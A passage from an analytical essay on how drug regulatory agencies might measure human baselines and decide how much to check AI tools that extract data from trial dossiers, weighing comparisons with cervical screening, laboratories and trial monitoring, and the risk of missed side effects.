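Agencies also lack a measured human baseline, since the published error rates come mainly from journal articles. Without one, an agency can't tell whether a tool meets a standard like the one in draft Annex 22, which requires it to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. An agency could measure a baseline by studying its own past reviews. The study should compare people working alone, people working with the tool, and the tool's unchecked output, because MAVARIC shows that the three can rank in an unexpected order.

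Trial reports are moderately consistent because companies follow a common layout, but scans, tables and diseases differ from report to report. A vendor can also change the language model, whereas laboratories write their own rules and can keep them fixed.

The fallback works for facts the tool has extracted, because a reviewer can check them on the cited page. But if the tool has missed something, she still has to search the dossier to find it.

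### Why the comparison may fail

The best argument against the comparison is that screening programmes and laboratories start with a complete set of items. Every woman screened has a slide or a mammogram, and every blood test has a result, so staff can count them and see whether any are missing. An extraction tool has to find the items as well as read them, and an item it overlooks gets no confidence score that could flag it for a person to check.

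Of the four examples, only clinical trials have the same problem, and the case for less checking is weakest there. Up to 11.8 per cent of side effects appeared on the forms only after a monitor's check. Sheetz and colleagues accepted that remote review can't always reveal whether a hospital has failed to report a side effect. They suggested sending monitors to hospitals that report unusually few. An agency could similarly check dossiers in which a tool finds unusually few side effects, but the dossier of a drug with a good safety record would look the same as one the tool had read badly.

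A missed finding can also do more harm in drug review than in cervical screening. An abnormality missed in screening puts one woman at risk, and England's programme at the time of MAVARIC invited women back after three or five years. If an agency misses a pattern of liver injury, everyone who takes the drug may be at risk, and the agency may not read the dossier again for years. A miss rate of 3.1 per cent might be acceptable in cervical screening but far too high for deaths in a drug trial.

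A large laboratory can collect 50,000 test reports within days, but an agency may need years to collect enough dossiers of one kind. Taking more values from each dossier can't substitute for having more dossiers, because errors tend to cluster within a dossier.

These objections are strong for side effects and deaths, which a tool has to search for. They are much weaker for a form with a fixed box for each fact, such as the drug's dose, the number of patients or the trial's start date. An empty box is as easy to notice as a missing blood result, and someone can check a filled one against a known page. For these fields, an agency could follow the design of the AutoPap approval and leave unchecked the quarter of entries least likely to be wrong, while still checking all critical values, such as doses. It could use most of the time saved to check the entries most likely to be wrong a second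 time.
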